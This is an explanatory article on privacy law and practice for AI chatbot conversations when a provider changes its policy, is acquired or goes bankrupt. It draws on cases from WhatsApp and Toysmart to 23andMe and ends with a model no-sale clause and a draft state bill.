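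Notice protects users less than consent does, because a buyer that wanted to start selling old chats could email users an opt-out, and many would never open the email. But the same provision does not authorize retroactive policy changes that would break the state's law on unfair and deceptive practices. The FTC's opt-in rule for retroactive changes also applies to a new owner. Since 2025, California has required buyers to honor any opt-out from sale or sharing that a user gave the previous owner.

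The exception probably wouldn't cover a deal like the one SpaceX reportedly discussed. A company that buys only a defunct startup's customer records hasn't obviously taken control of any part of a business. If the exception doesn't apply, California law would treat the deal as an ordinary sale of personal information, provided the startup was large enough for the Act to apply. An unsuccessful bidder doesn't take control of anything either, though showing it data may not count as a sale if the seller gets nothing in return.

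In Europe, it matters whether the data move to a different company. If a buyer acquires the shares, the same company remains responsible for the data under the GDPR. In an asset purchase, seller and buyer each need a legal basis for the transfer, and the buyer normally has to inform users within a month. The buyer also inherits the purpose for which the seller collected the data. If it keeps running the chatbot, it can reasonably argue that it is using the chats for the same purpose. That argument is much weaker if it shuts the chatbot down and trains an unrelated model on the chats. Constantin similarly argues, about the startup records, that a defunct European company can't sell data rights it never had.

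OpenAI's June 2026 policy for Europe has the same business-transfer clause as its American one. Under the clause, Europeans' data may be transferred, but any transfer must still be lawful. In 2024, Germany's data protection authorities advised sellers not to give bidders customers' personal data during negotiations, with narrow exceptions. In 2015, Bavaria's authority fined both buyer and seller after an online shop sold its customers' email addresses without proper consent.

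### "Nothing" would change at WhatsApp

In February 2014 Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp, a messaging app with about 450 million monthly users, for $19 billion. WhatsApp carried no ads and collected little information about its users. Its co-founder Jan Koum wrote that "nothing" would change for users. A month later he said WhatsApp would not have joined Facebook if that had meant changing its values. WhatsApp's privacy policy already had a business-transfer clause, so Koum was promising users more than the policy did.

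In April 2014 the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau warned Facebook and WhatsApp that WhatsApp's promises to its users would still apply after Facebook bought it. Facebook would need users' affirmative consent before using previously collected data in ways that contradicted those promises.

Facebook told the European Commission, which reviews large mergers in the EU, that it had no reliable way to automatically link people's WhatsApp accounts to their Facebook accounts. It said this in its merger filing and again when the Commission followed up. The Commission approved the deal in October 2014.

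In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it would start giving Facebook its users' phone numbers and information about how they used the app. Facebook could use this to suggest friends and show more relevant ads. Existing users had a limited time to refuse these uses, but new users did not get this choice. WhatsApp would still send Facebook data about people who refused, for other purposes such as fighting spam. After pressure from European data protection authorities, Facebook paused the use of the data for ads in Europe that November.

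In May 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving it incorrect or misleading information. It found that matching accounts automatically had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook employees had known this. Facebook said the errors in its filings were not intentional. The Commission let its approval stand because it had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts and had found no serious harm to competition.

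The fine was less than 1% of the purchase price. Facebook received it for misleading a regulator, and it was unrelated to Koum's assurance to users. The FTC never announced a case over the 2016 change, despite its letter.

The buyer of an AI chat company could get much more user data than Facebook got from WhatsApp. WhatsApp had finished introducing end-to-end encryption a few months before the policy change, so neither company could read users' messages. AI chat providers can normally read what their users write, and a new owner could too.

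### Google's commitments on Fitbit

Google announced in November 2019 that it would buy Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, for $2.1 billion. It said at once that it would not use Fitbit health data for Google ads. At that point, this was much like Koum's assurance. But the Commission was concerned that the data would strengthen Google's position in advertising, and in December 2020 it approved the purchase only after Google had turned the assurance into binding commitments:

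- Google may not use health and wellness data from Fitbit and similar devices for advertising, including search ads.
- Google must store these data separately from the data it uses for advertising.
- Users must be able to refuse the use of these data in other Google services, such as Maps.
- An independent trustee, with technical experts, checks that Google complies.

The commitments last ten years, and the Commission can extend the one on advertising for up to ten more. If Google breaks them, the Commission can impose heavy fines or revoke its approval.

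Google's commitments to the European Commission are far more useful to users than what WhatsApp's users had, mainly because someone has access to the company's systems and the job of checking that it complies. But the commitments will eventually expire, and they protect only users in the European Economic Area, so Americans have to rely on Google's own statement. The Commission got them because it saw a threat to competition, and it might not see one if a company with no advertising business bought a small chatbot.

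Most acquisitions get no such conditions. In the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, the legal scholar Erika Douglas compared companies' privacy policies before and after their acquisitions. She found that the effects on privacy were more variable and more harmful than privacy law assumes. In several deals, the company had failed to get adequate consent, or the buyer later changed the policy to use personal data in unexpected ways. Other deals seemed to improve privacy. A large buyer may have better security and more lawyers than a startup.

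### X, xAI and SpaceX

The companies behind Grok have changed ownership more often than those behind any other large chatbot. At first, Elon Musk controlled the social network X and the AI company xAI as separate companies. In its 2024 policy, xAI called itself "a separate company from X Corp" and said that X's policy, not xAI's, covered people who used Grok on X.

Fortune (2024) reported in October that, starting in November, a new X privacy policy would let outside "collaborators" train AI on user data. X had therefore given itself the right to supply user data to other AI companies four months before xAI bought it in exchange for shares.

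SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then acquired xAI on February 2, 2026 (Berg, 2026, *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*). Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) put the combined value at $1.25 trillion. xAI's shareholders received SpaceX shares, according to the research firm Sacra, so SpaceX bought the company rather than its assets, and xAI didn't have to transfer the chats.

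The most visible change affected SpaceX's own customers. In mid-January, SpaceX revised the privacy policy of Starlink, its satellite internet service, to allow AI training on personal information. *Starlink allows third-party collaborators to use personal information globally* (Duong, 2026) reports that Starlink also removed its statements about not selling user data. SpaceX was in merger talks with xAI at the time, according to *Starlink updates privacy policy to allow consumer data to train AI* (TechCentral, 2026). The new policy suited a company about to acquire an AI developer, though the policy change and the talks may be unconnected. As at X, the policy changed before the purchase, so a customer who started checking the policy on the day of the deal would have missed the change.

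In July, Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* that the company behind Grok had changed its name. Since October 12, according to SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), Grok's users have had an agreement with SpaceXAI LLC, which now calls itself SpaceXSI.

The new name could have a legal effect in California. The Act treats a parent company and its subsidiary as one business if they share personal information and common branding, meaning a name or trademark that shows customers they belong together. "xAI" and "SpaceX" did not share such a name, so xAI might have needed a service-provider contract to keep the transfer of chats to its parent from counting as a sale. "SpaceXAI" includes the parent's name, which makes it easier to argue that such a transfer stays within one business. Nothing suggests that SpaceX chose the name for this reason.

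xAI's own policy also allowed this kind of disclosure. ConductAtlas' *Data shared with related companies* (2026) quotes a clause from July that let it give personal information to related companies for purposes such as customer management and technical operations. The policy has since changed, with a new version dated October 11. No public evidence shows that SpaceX or Starlink has received Grok chats, and none of the companies has published an account of what they exchange.

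In 2022, before Musk bought the company, Twitter paid $150 million and accepted an FTC order because it had used phone numbers and email addresses supplied for account security to target ads. Musk's deals did not end the order, which still applies to the company under its new name, X. According to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026), X asked the FTC to scrap the order, arguing that it obstructs work on AI. X would not have needed the FTC's permission to replace the old privacy policy.

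### TikTok's new American owners

On January 22, 2026, a joint venture took over much of TikTok's American business. The software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each hold 15% of the venture, and TikTok's Chinese developer, ByteDance, kept 19.9%.

Americans who opened the app that day had to accept a new privacy policy to continue. TikTok now listed "AI interactions" among the data it collects, including prompts, uploaded files and its AI tools' replies. It also broadened its rights to collect precise locations, with the user's permission, and to use its data for ads outside TikTok.

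The old policy covered user content in general terms and may already have included prompts, so the new text doesn't prove many users' complaint that the new owners wanted more data. The joint venture did give users little time to decide. Those who disliked the new terms could delete their accounts, but could not keep using TikTok under the old ones.

The TikTok deal was meant to put Americans' data out of the Chinese government's reach, and Oracle is responsible for securing that data. The deal did not make the data less useful for advertising. ByteDance's side kept TikTok's U.S. advertising and shopping business, so the two sides presumably still exchange some user information.

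### Wearables that record conversations

In 2025 two large companies bought small makers of AI devices that people wear to record and summarize their conversations. These recordings can be more sensitive than typed chats. They also include friends, colleagues and strangers who never accepted the device maker's privacy policy.

Amazon announced in July that it was buying Bee, which sold a $50 wristband. Bee had told customers that it didn't store their audio or use it to train AI, but it did keep transcripts. When asked about privacy, Amazon said that it had never been in the business of selling customers' personal information and that it would give Bee's users more control. Neither of Amazon's statements commits it to Bee's old rules or stops it from using the transcripts to improve its Alexa assistant or choose ads. It isn't publicly known whether Amazon has done so.

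Meta bought Limitless, the maker of a recording pendant, in December. Limitless stopped selling the device but said it would support existing customers for at least another year. To continue, customers had to accept new terms and a new privacy policy. Those who preferred to leave could export or delete their recordings. Limitless ended the service in the EU, the United Kingdom and some other places.

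Limitless handled old data better than many companies do, because it gave customers a real choice about recordings they had already made. But the choice came after the sale, and customers who refused were left with a pendant that no longer worked as intended. Meta has not published a detailed account of what it does with the recordings of customers who stayed.

### Inflection after Microsoft

Inflection made Pi, a chatbot for friendly and supportive conversation. In March 2024 the company reported six million monthly users, who had exchanged more than four billion messages with Pi. That month Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its staff. Microsoft reportedly agreed to pay about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models.

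Inflection stayed a separate company, turned to business customers and kept Pi running. The British competition authority decided the arrangement counted as a merger under its rules, but cleared it that September. Its review was about competition, and it attached no conditions about Pi's conversations.

There is no public evidence that Microsoft received those conversations. Inflection AI does not name Microsoft in its June 2026 policy, and it denies selling or sharing personal information. It deletes users' messages within about 15 days of a request, with some exceptions, but keeps Pi's replies "indefinitely" for limited purposes. If a user told Pi about her divorce, a reply sympathizing about it could remain after her message was deleted, and a future buyer could acquire that reply.

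Character.AI shows how this kind of deal can go wrong later. In August 2024 Google hired its founders and licensed its technology, but the chats stayed with the company. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* later reported that the company was talking to possible buyers. It is now in bankruptcy, and the chats may be sold with it. Google's deal may not have caused the bankruptcy, since running a popular chatbot is expensive for anyone, but it did leave the company without the people who knew the business best.

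### OpenAI's restructuring and SpaceX's filing

A company can also restructure without being sold. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit that controls it became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27%.

OpenAI's business-transfer clause covers a "reorganization", which would include a restructuring like this one, but the chats appear to have stayed with the company that runs the service. OpenAI's May 2026 policy names OpenAI OpCo, LLC as responsible for the data of users outside the European Economic Area and Switzerland. The OpenAI Foundation has its own privacy policy, which does not apply to OpenAI OpCo or ChatGPT. This evidence is indirect, since neither policy describes what happened to user data during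 the restructuring.

Selling shares on a stock market doesn't transfer any chats either, because the company keeps them when its shareholders change. But the company must publish a detailed account of its business. SpaceX filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on May 20. According to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026), SpaceX reported in a June version that Grok's AI features had roughly 117 million monthly users, up from 89 million three months earlier.

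A company's filings to investors give users some indirect protection. If the company misstates how it handles user data, investors may be able to sue for their losses. They often have more money at stake than a user with a $20 subscription, and they don't have to prove that a privacy policy is a contract. But they can recover only what the false statement cost them as shareholders, and a company that tells them it plans to earn more from its users' chats has not misled them.

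## What happens to them when the company goes bankrupt?

When an AI chat provider goes bankrupt in the United States, whoever runs the bankruptcy can usually sell its users' conversations to pay its debts. Federal law has a rule for selling personal data in bankruptcy, but it applies only if the company's privacy policy prohibited the transfer, and most chatbot companies' policies allow it. When the rule applies, the sale usually goes ahead with conditions. The rule doesn't apply to a company that closes without going to bankruptcy court.

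### Why user data can end up paying creditors

When a company files for bankruptcy, everything it owns becomes part of an estate, which goes toward paying its creditors. In a Chapter 7 case, a trustee sells the assets and the business ends. In a Chapter 11 case, the managers normally stay in charge while they reorganize the company or sell it. In both cases, the people in charge are supposed to raise as much as they can. A failed chatbot company may have little to sell except its brand, software and user records, since it probably rents its computers.

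Bankruptcy also weakens the usual reasons for keeping a promise. In *Privacy Theater in the Bankruptcy Courts* (2023), the law professor Christopher Bradley points out that a healthy company worries about its reputation and fines, while a failing one may have no future customers to lose and no money to pay a fine. A failing company also tends to lose the engineers who know how to look after the data. A user who wins damages for a broken promise is normally paid after the company's secured lenders, and may receive a few cents on the dollar.

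### Toysmart and the law it produced

The online toy shop Toysmart told its customers that "your information will never be shared with a third party". When the business failed in 2000, it advertised the sale of its records on about 190,000 customers. The records included some information about children.

Bradley's *Privacy for Sale* (2023) recounts that the FTC sued to stop the sale, then settled within two weeks. Under the settlement, Toysmart could sell the records only to a "qualified buyer", meaning a company in the same line of business that also bought Toysmart's core assets and agreed to follow its privacy policy. The buyer would need customers to opt in before applying a weaker policy to those records.

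Two of the five FTC commissioners dissented because Toysmart's promise had no exceptions. The attorneys general of at least 44 states also objected, and wanted Toysmart to sell only the records of customers who opted in. The judge put off her decision until there was a buyer, but the dispute drove bidders away. In January 2001, the court let a subsidiary of Disney, Toysmart's majority owner, pay $50,000 to have the records destroyed.

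Toysmart's customers did get what the company had promised them, because the fight was very public and the company's owner had a family-friendly brand to protect. Users of a small chatbot company couldn't count on either.

Congress responded in 2005. Senator Patrick Leahy, who sponsored the new rules, said they would prevent future cases like Toysmart. The American Bankruptcy Institute describes three changes to the Bankruptcy Code:

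- Section 101(41A) defines "personally identifiable information".
- Section 363(b)(1) restricts its sale if the company had a policy, in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing, that prohibited transferring it to unaffiliated parties. The sale must then either be consistent with the policy or get the court's approval after a review by a consumer privacy ombudsman.
- Section 332 sets out the ombudsman's job, which is to tell the court about the policy, the likely effects on consumers and any less harmful alternatives.

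Jimerson Birr's *Data Sales Under Section 363* (2026) stresses that none of this bans data sales outright. Even a sale that breaks the company's promise can go ahead if nobody shows that it would violate some other law, such as Section 5 of the FTC Act. As Bradley reads the text, the sale's opponents have to prove that it is illegal, but most users won't know that there is a hearing.

### Two policies for the same chatbot

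Suppose Larch, the invented chatbot company with two million users, runs out of money and wants to sell their chats. Under Policy A, it has told users, "We will never transfer your personal information to another company." Policy B adds "except in a merger or bankruptcy."

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Did the policy prohibit this transfer on the day Larch filed? | Yes | No |
| Does the court need an ombudsman's advice? | Yes, from one appointed at least seven days before the hearing | No, though the judge can still ask for it |
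| What does the court check about the data? | Whether anyone has shown that the sale would break another law | Often only that the sale fits the policy |
| Likely result | Sale to a similar company that accepts Larch's policy | Sale on terms that Larch and the buyer negotiate |

Larch's users may have read and relied on the same first ten words in both cases, but the last six determine whether anyone independent reviews the sale. Section 5 still applies under Policy B, but someone has to raise it.

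Larch could even start with Policy A and switch to Policy B a week before filing. Under a literal reading of section 363(b)(1), only the policy in force on the filing date matters. Some ombudsmen have rejected that reading. General Motors added a clause permitting transfers about a month before its 2009 bankruptcy, but the ombudsman applied the earlier policies. The FTC's rule against retroactive changes supports his approach, but Bradley thinks it is a minority view.

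The usual promise not to "sell" data doesn't help much in bankruptcy, because California doesn't count a transfer to a new owner of the business as a sale. OpenAI or Anthropic could give its users' chats to a buyer and still truthfully say it had never sold them.

Larch has other ways around the rule. Section 363 covers sales outside the ordinary course of business, so it may not apply to a company that regularly sold data before it failed. The ombudsman requirement also doesn't cover a sale that is part of a Chapter 11 plan, which sets out how a company will pay its creditors. Bradley found no case in which a court appointed an ombudsman for a sale under a plan. The casino company Caesars sold data on millions of customers without an ombudsman.

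### Does a chat count as personal information?

Even Policy A protects a chat only if the chat fits the Bankruptcy Code's definition of personally identifiable information, which Congress wrote with customer lists in mind. The definition starts with a person's name, home address, email address, home phone number, Social Security number and credit card number, if the person supplied them to get a product or service mainly for personal, family or household purposes.

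Other information counts only if it is linked to one of those six. It must also be a birth date or similar detail, or something that would lead to people contacting or identifying her if it were disclosed. No court appears to have decided how this applies to chats. Larch's data would probably come out like this:

| What Larch sells | Does it meet the definition? |
|---|---|
| Chats together with users' email addresses | The addresses do, which should be enough to bring in an ombudsman |
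| A chat without an email address in which the user gives her full name and home address | Probably, though Larch could argue that she didn't supply them to get the service |
| A chat about a lump under her arm, with no name or address | Probably not |
| A saved memory that she is afraid of failure | Probably not, since it doesn't identify her |
| Chats about her job from an account she uses for work | Probably not, because the purpose isn't personal |

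This definition makes some sense for a shop's mailing list, because without the names and addresses there is little left to sell. But a company that wants to train an AI model on Larch's chats does not need email addresses, so Larch could remove them and argue that section 363(b)(1) no longer applies. If that argument succeeded, users would lose the ombudsman, even though the text could still reveal who wrote it and California might still treat it as personal information.

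### RadioShack

RadioShack, an American electronics chain, had a privacy policy close to Policy A when it went bankrupt in February 2015. It had promised online not to sell or rent customers' personal information to anyone at any time, and had made a similar promise about its mailing list on signs in its shops. It held records on 117 million people.

Texas led dozens of states in objecting to the sale. AT&T and Apple also objected because they considered some of the data from phone and computer sales theirs. But Jessica Rich, who then ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, suggested in a letter to the ombudsman that the FTC would be much less concerned if the buyer met conditions like those in the Toysmart settlement.

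After mediation, General Wireless bought the RadioShack brand and part of the data for $26.2 million. It got customers' names and mailing addresses, and the email addresses of people who had been active in the previous two years. It also got seven of the 170 fields RadioShack held about purchases, such as the store, the date, the item and the price. It did not get phone numbers, birth dates, Social Security numbers or payment card numbers. Customers could opt out before the transfer.

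This was a much better result than an open auction, but RadioShack still sold data it had promised never to sell. The buyer, General Wireless, filed for bankruptcy itself less than two years later, in March 2017, which shows that bankruptcy can put a buyer's promises at risk too.

The FTC and the states also had an easier task than they would with Larch, because they could strike the sensitive fields from a list of 170. A chatbot's most sensitive data is mixed into the text, so the parties would have to trust software to find it or leave out whole conversations.

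### 23andMe

The genetic testing company 23andMe held data on about 15 million people when it filed for bankruptcy on March 23, 2025. A breach in 2023 had already exposed nearly seven million profiles, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Genetic Promises Under the Microscope*.

23andMe had a version of Policy B. Its policies allowed it to sell customers' data to other firms, according to Reuters' *FTC concerned about privacy protections in 23andMe bankruptcy*. But The Record reports that 23andMe had also said its privacy statement "will apply to your personal information" after the data passed to a new owner.

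FTC chair Andrew Ferguson relied on that sentence in a March 31 letter to the U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies. He wrote that any buyer should "expressly agree to be bound by" 23andMe's policies, according to MT Newswires' *FTC Chief Stresses Importance of 23andMe Privacy Protections in Bankruptcy* (2025). CFO Dive reports that he cited section 363(b)(1). His argument makes sense even though the policy allowed a sale. If the policy's protections follow the data, a sale to a buyer that rejects them is inconsistent with the policy, and the restriction applies again.

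From the start, 23andMe required bidders to agree to comply with its privacy policy, according to the Petrie-Flom Center. It also agreed to an ombudsman. The drug company Regeneron won the first auction at $256 million, but after another round of bidding, TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, won at $305 million.

In June, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued to block any sale of genetic data without each customer's express consent. In his report, the ombudsman, privacy scholar Neil Richards, questioned whether customers had really agreed to a sale in bankruptcy and favored asking for their separate consent. Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale on June 27 without requiring it.

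The structure of the deal mattered. 23andMe moved the data into a new subsidiary and sold TTAM the subsidiary, which helped it answer the argument that it was giving genetic data to a third party. Most of the states dropped their objections, although California and a few others did not. TTAM also accepted several conditions:

- It would follow 23andMe's existing privacy policies.
- Customers could still delete their data or withdraw from research at any time.
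- They would get an email before the sale closed.
- TTAM would set up a consumer privacy advisory board and offer two years of identity theft monitoring.
- It would limit who could receive the genetic data in a later sale.

Bloomberg Government's *FTC Demands 23andMe Privacy Be Safeguarded in Bankruptcy* (2025) reports that several attorneys general had urged residents to request deletion of their data quickly. By June 10, before the outcome was known, about 1.9 million customers had done so, or 15% by the company's count. They could do this because 23andMe kept operating and its delete function still worked. A chatbot company that couldn't pay its cloud bill might not be able to delete data on request.

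The case shows how useful it is for a policy to say that its protections still apply after the data is transferred. None of the business-transfer clauses of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Perplexity, Character.AI or Inflection requires this. If Character.AI went bankrupt, its lawyers could therefore make the Policy B argument. The FTC and the states could still object, but they wouldn't have a sentence like 23andMe's to quote.

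### What do ombudsmen achieve?

Bradley and his research assistants searched bankruptcy records from 2005 to mid-2020 for sales of consumer data in which an ombudsman filed a written report, and found 141 cases. About 60% involved retailers, and the rest included media, health, hospitality and finance companies. Thirty-three people served as ombudsmen, and the seven busiest accounted for two-thirds of the cases.

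The reports mostly recommended the same thing:

| Recommendation | Share of the 141 cases |
|---|---|
| Standard qualified-buyer conditions, as in Toysmart | 84% |
| Notice to customers | At least 68% |
| A limit on later changes to the privacy policy | 48% |
| Customers' opt-in before such changes | 13% |
| Sale without qualified-buyer conditions | 1% (one case) |

The Toysmart settlement has become the standard for sales of personal data that break a privacy policy, although no court ever approved it. *The Sale of Personally Identifiable Information in Bankruptcy* (2019) also calls the settlement's conditions the template for such sales.

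The third row matters most for a chatbot. If Larch's buyer can adopt a weaker policy a month later, the buyer's promise to follow the old one protects users very little. In about half the cases, the ombudsman's report didn't mention this problem. The FTC could still treat a retroactive change as unfair, but it would have to notice the change and bring a case.

Customers rarely used their right to refuse. Bradley found figures for four sales:

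| Company | Customers notified | Opted out |
|---|---|---|
| Loot Crate, a subscription box service | 5,300,000 | 0.5% |
| Choxi, an online retailer | 2,190,000 | 1.4% |
| Coach America, a bus operator | 97,000 | 1.5% |
| QSL of Medina, a restaurant company | 82,782 | 1.8% |

About ten times that share of 23andMe's customers asked the company to delete their data. Genetic data is more alarming than a record of restaurant visits, and the case was on the news for weeks. Still, the gap suggests that a low opt-out rate is poor evidence that customers don't mind, since many of them probably never opened the email.

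Bradley calls the system "privacy theater" because it makes the public feel protected while doing little. The typical report was 15 pages long, with much of it copied from earlier reports, occasionally including their typing errors. In a fifth of the cases, the ombudsman filed the report less than a week after being appointed. The median fee was about $13,900, though the case of the bookseller Borders cost more than $305,000. Only eight of the 141 cases had reports stating or suggesting that the ombudsman's work had changed the deal.

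He is even more critical of how easily companies avoid an ombudsman. In the cases he found, every company that argued its policy allowed the transfer succeeded. Lawyers now routinely add a sentence saying that no ombudsman is needed, and one case with such a sentence was about oil and gas properties. Before its 2020 bankruptcy, Le Tote, which owned the department store Lord & Taylor, hired a woman who often serves as an ombudsman. She wrote a 15-page statement concluding that the court didn't need an ombudsman.

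Some ombudsmen defend their work by arguing that a solvent buyer will protect data better than a bankrupt company that has lost its technical staff. That is often true, but destroying the data is also an option, and Bradley found that ombudsmen rarely suggest it. Most seem to see themselves as mediators between customers and creditors, although nobody else in the courtroom usually speaks for the customers.

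The count of eight changed deals probably understates the ombudsmen's influence. Sellers know what an ombudsman will ask for, so they may look for a qualified buyer before an ombudsman is appointed. Bradley acknowledges that the study can't measure this effect, because it has no comparison with similar sales where no ombudsman could be appointed.

*Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* (2025), an unsigned *Harvard Law Review* note, uses Bradley's data and agrees with much of his criticism. But it argues for keeping ombudsmen and giving them more power, whereas Bradley thinks government lawyers or the judge could do most of an ombudsman's work. Its main example is the bankruptcy of Celsius, a cryptocurrency lender with financial data on about 600,000 customers.

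Celsius argued that it didn't need an ombudsman because the sale would comply with its policy. The judge appointed one anyway, saying a neutral third party would help. The ombudsman's 86-page report examined the particular risks to Celsius's customers and suggested leaving some inactive accounts out of the sale. By the end of June 2023, she had charged about $127,000.

The Celsius and 23andMe bankruptcies came after Bradley's study ended, and their reports were far more thorough than the ones he describes. They were also famous cases involving unusually sensitive data. A large chatbot company's bankruptcy would probably get the same attention, but a small companion app with 50,000 users might get a 15-page report, or none.

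The note also shows why creditors resist asking for consent. When Borders sold its customer list to Barnes & Noble in 2011, the ombudsman wanted customers to opt in before some of their data was transferred. Barnes & Noble replied that this "would destroy the value of the transaction", because most people would not answer. It was probably right, but it is questionable to pay creditors with data whose value depends on not asking customers.

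### When nobody goes to court

Many failed start-ups never file for bankruptcy, because it is slow, public and expensive. An ombudsman has no role in any of the alternatives.

In an assignment for the benefit of creditors, the company hands everything it owns to an assignee, usually a firm that specializes in closing businesses. The assignee sells the assets and pays the creditors. State law governs the process, which in California normally involves no judge. The wearables maker Jawbone, which had recorded its users' sleep and movement, closed this way in 2017.

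A lender can also take the data. Start-up loans often give the lender a claim on all the company's assets, which can include its databases. If Larch stops repaying its loan, the lender can sell the databases privately as long as the terms are commercially reasonable. The lender has to notify Larch and certain other creditors, but not the users who wrote the chats. It also has no relationship with those users to protect, which is the situation the qualified-buyer rule was meant to prevent.

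Consumer protection law still applies to all of these deals, but regulators can't object to a private sale they have never heard of.

A market for failed companies' internal data already exists. In 2026, SimpleClosure, a company that helps start-ups shut down, introduced a service called Asset Hub. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email* reports that the service lets these start-ups license their source code, documents, emails and workplace chats from Slack. AI developers use such records to build simulated offices where AI agents practice tasks. Particle.news' *Shuttered Startups Are Selling Slack and Email Archives to Train AI*, citing *Forbes*, reports nearly 100 such deals in a year, typically for $10,000 to $100,000 each. One former chief executive said she had received hundreds of thousands of dollars for her company's archives.

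These are employees' messages, and none of the reports describes a sale of chatbot users' conversations. But employees' messages can include those conversations. If a chatbot gives a user dangerous advice about her medication, an engineer may well paste the exchange into Slack to ask a colleague what went wrong. Her conversation is then in the archive, but not labeled as user data.

SimpleClosure says it removes all personally identifiable information first, according to beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. Futurism calls the data "supposedly" anonymized. Names and email addresses are fairly easy to remove, but removing every identifying detail from years of informal messages is much harder. A buyer that wants realistic office conversations also has a reason to want those details left in.

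Other companies just switch the service off. Users of Soulmate, a companion chatbot, got about a week's warning before it closed in September 2023. New Computer, the maker of the companion app Dot, gave users about a month to download their data before it closed in October 2025. But downloading a chat doesn't delete the company's copy. Users can only know that copy is gone if the company deletes it and somebody checks, and after the closure the company may have no employees left to ask.

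Accounts abandoned by a failed business customer can also be a risk, even when the chat provider is still in business. In January 2025, the security researcher Dylan Ayrey showed that he could buy a failed start-up's expired web domain, recreate its employees' email addresses and use them to sign in to the company's old accounts, including one for ChatGPT.

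## What would make the promise harder to break?

A provider can't sell, leak or hand over conversations that it doesn't have or can't read. The most reliable protection is therefore to run a model on one's own computer, and the next most reliable is to use a service that processes chats inside sealed hardware. Legal measures work best against revised policies and new owners. They work less well against trackers, which have already sent the data elsewhere by the time anyone enforces the law.

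The table rates seven measures by whether they would still protect a user's conversations in each of four events:

| Measure | Revised policy | Tracker leak | Acquisition | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business contract with zero data retention | Yes, while the contract lasts | Mostly | Yes, for past chats | Yes, for past chats |
| Clause that requires fresh consent and binds successors | Yes, for past chats | No | Mostly | Partly |
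| Regulator's order | Yes, if it covers the practice | Partly | Mostly | Partly |
| Law against selling chats | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Deletion and temporary chats | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Mostly |
| Sealed servers and keys that only users hold | Yes, for past chats | Only if the app has no trackers | Yes, for past chats | Yes, for past chats |
| Model on the user's own device | Yes | Only if the app has no trackers | Yes | Yes |

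### Contracts under which the provider keeps nothing

A business that connects its software to a model through an API can sometimes negotiate zero data retention. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that OpenAI never logs prompts or answers for customers with this agreement. OpenAI normally keeps API logs for 30 days.

Suppose a clinic uses such an account to summarize patients' letters. If OpenAI weakens its privacy policy, the clinic still has its contract. If OpenAI is sold or goes bankrupt, it has no old letters to pass on. A new owner could decline to renew the contract, and bankruptcy law lets a company abandon many of its contracts, but either change would affect only later letters. Trackers are also less of a danger because the clinic's software contacts OpenAI's servers without loading a ChatGPT page, though the clinic could still put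 a tracker in its own patient app.

Ordinary ChatGPT users don't get these terms. The clinic's patients benefit from them but probably can't enforce them, since they didn't sign the contract. And the clinic has to take OpenAI's word that it logs nothing.

### What an enforceable no-sale clause would say

A consumer chatbot could give everyone some of the same protection by putting a stronger clause in its terms. In plain words, the clause might read:

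> "Your conversations" means what you type or upload, our replies, chat titles, saved memories and anything we infer from these, including copies without your name. We will not sell, rent, license or disclose your conversations to anyone else, including through trackers, whether or not they pay us. However, we may disclose them to companies that process them for us under a contract banning any other use, to anyone you specifically ask us to send them to, and where the law compels us. If we weaken this clause, the change will cover only what you write afterward, unless you agree to a separate request to apply it to older conversations. If you don't answer that request, we will take that as a no. Nobody may take over your conversations in a merger, sale or bankruptcy without first agreeing in writing to follow this clause. If they refuse, we will delete the conversations. We will not show your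 conversations to bidders. This clause is part of our contract with you and overrides the rest of our terms. If we break it, we will pay you $500, and you may sue us in court, alone or with others.

The first two points settle whether a chat title is personal information and whether a free analytics tool counts as payment. They wouldn't stop a badly configured tracker from leaking data, so the table marks the clause "No" for leaks. Users would, however, have a much better claim after a leak.

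The fourth point depends on how the provider asks for consent. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) offers a good standard. The provider must ask for consent separately from its other terms, and refusing must be at least as prominent as agreeing and take no more steps. Anthropic's 2025 pop-up, with its large "Accept" button and a training switch that was already on, would have failed this standard.

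The fifth point gives users more protection than 23andMe's customers had, because it also covers what happens if the buyer refuses. It would bring in a privacy ombudsman under existing bankruptcy rules, but a judge could still approve a sale that breaks it. Bankruptcy courts also disregard many contract terms triggered solely by a bankruptcy filing, so the clause makes deletion depend on the buyer's refusal instead.

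The clause sets the sum at $500 because a user can rarely prove how much a disclosed secret harmed her. A court might not enforce a sum far above any reasonable estimate of the harm, so a provider can't make the clause stronger simply by promising a million dollars.

Neither OpenAI's business-transfer clause nor Anthropic's comes close to this. Providers have a reason to avoid it, because it would make their user data worth less to buyers and lenders. A regulator can impose similar terms on an unwilling company, as the FTC did with Gateway. The FTC's order against Twitter stayed in force after Musk bought the company. But regulators normally issue an order only after a company has broken a promise, and a bankrupt company may have no money for penalties.

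### The People-First Chatbot Bill

A statute would restrict providers whether or not they were willing to restrict themselves. Winters, Williams and Bouffard wrote a model bill for state lawmakers on behalf of three advocacy groups, the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and Fairplay. The bill was released on December 9, 2025, according to EPIC's *Privacy Daily* (2025), and EPIC reports that more than 70 organizations have endorsed it.

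Under the bill, a chatbot provider could not:

- sell a user's chat logs
- use chats to decide whether to show someone an ad, what to advertise or how to present it
- train on adults' chats without their consent, or on minors' chats at all
- keep a chat log for more than ten years, unless the law requires it

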